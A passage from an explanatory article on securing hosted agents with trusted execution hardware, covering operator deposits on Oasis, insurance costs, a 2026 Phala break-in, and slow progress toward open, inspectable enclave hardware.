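Oasis also requires approval by vote before anyone can join the group of machines that manages its keys. On some of its networks, an operator must deposit at least 5 million ROSE, its cryptocurrency. These rules run on the blockchain, so a forged report can't bypass them. Like the cost of an attack, a deposit deters theft only if it exceeds the total the operator could steal. A host with 200 agents and £1 million of unpaid orders could profitably abandon a £50,000 deposit.

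Insurance could cover the remaining losses. A 1% yearly chance of losing £1 million is an expected loss of £10,000 a year, or £50 for each of 200 agents, before the insurer's costs and profit. But a flaw in a popular chip could affect hundreds of insured companies in the same week, so an insurer would probably charge more or cap its total payout.

These limits are useful even when the chip works. In June 2026, an attacker used a flaw in an ordinary web interface to alter some customers' confidential virtual machines at Phala. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says the attacker's script may have read decrypted secrets, and tells affected customers to replace the machines and the secrets. A spending cap would limit the losses from that kind of break-in just as well as from a forged report.

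### Better hardware is years away

When they responded to TEE.fail, neither Intel nor AMD announced a server processor that would restore freshness protection to large memories.

*Physical integrity* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, a longer-term effort to build open hardware that outsiders can inspect. One of its projects, planned to take four years, would regenerate the signing key from tiny physical variations in the chip instead of storing it, so that probing the chip would tend to destroy the key. This should make keys harder to extract, but it wouldn't by itself stop a processor from reading old data, as in DDRop. The initiative also plans a complete new enclave design, which still needs a feasibility study.
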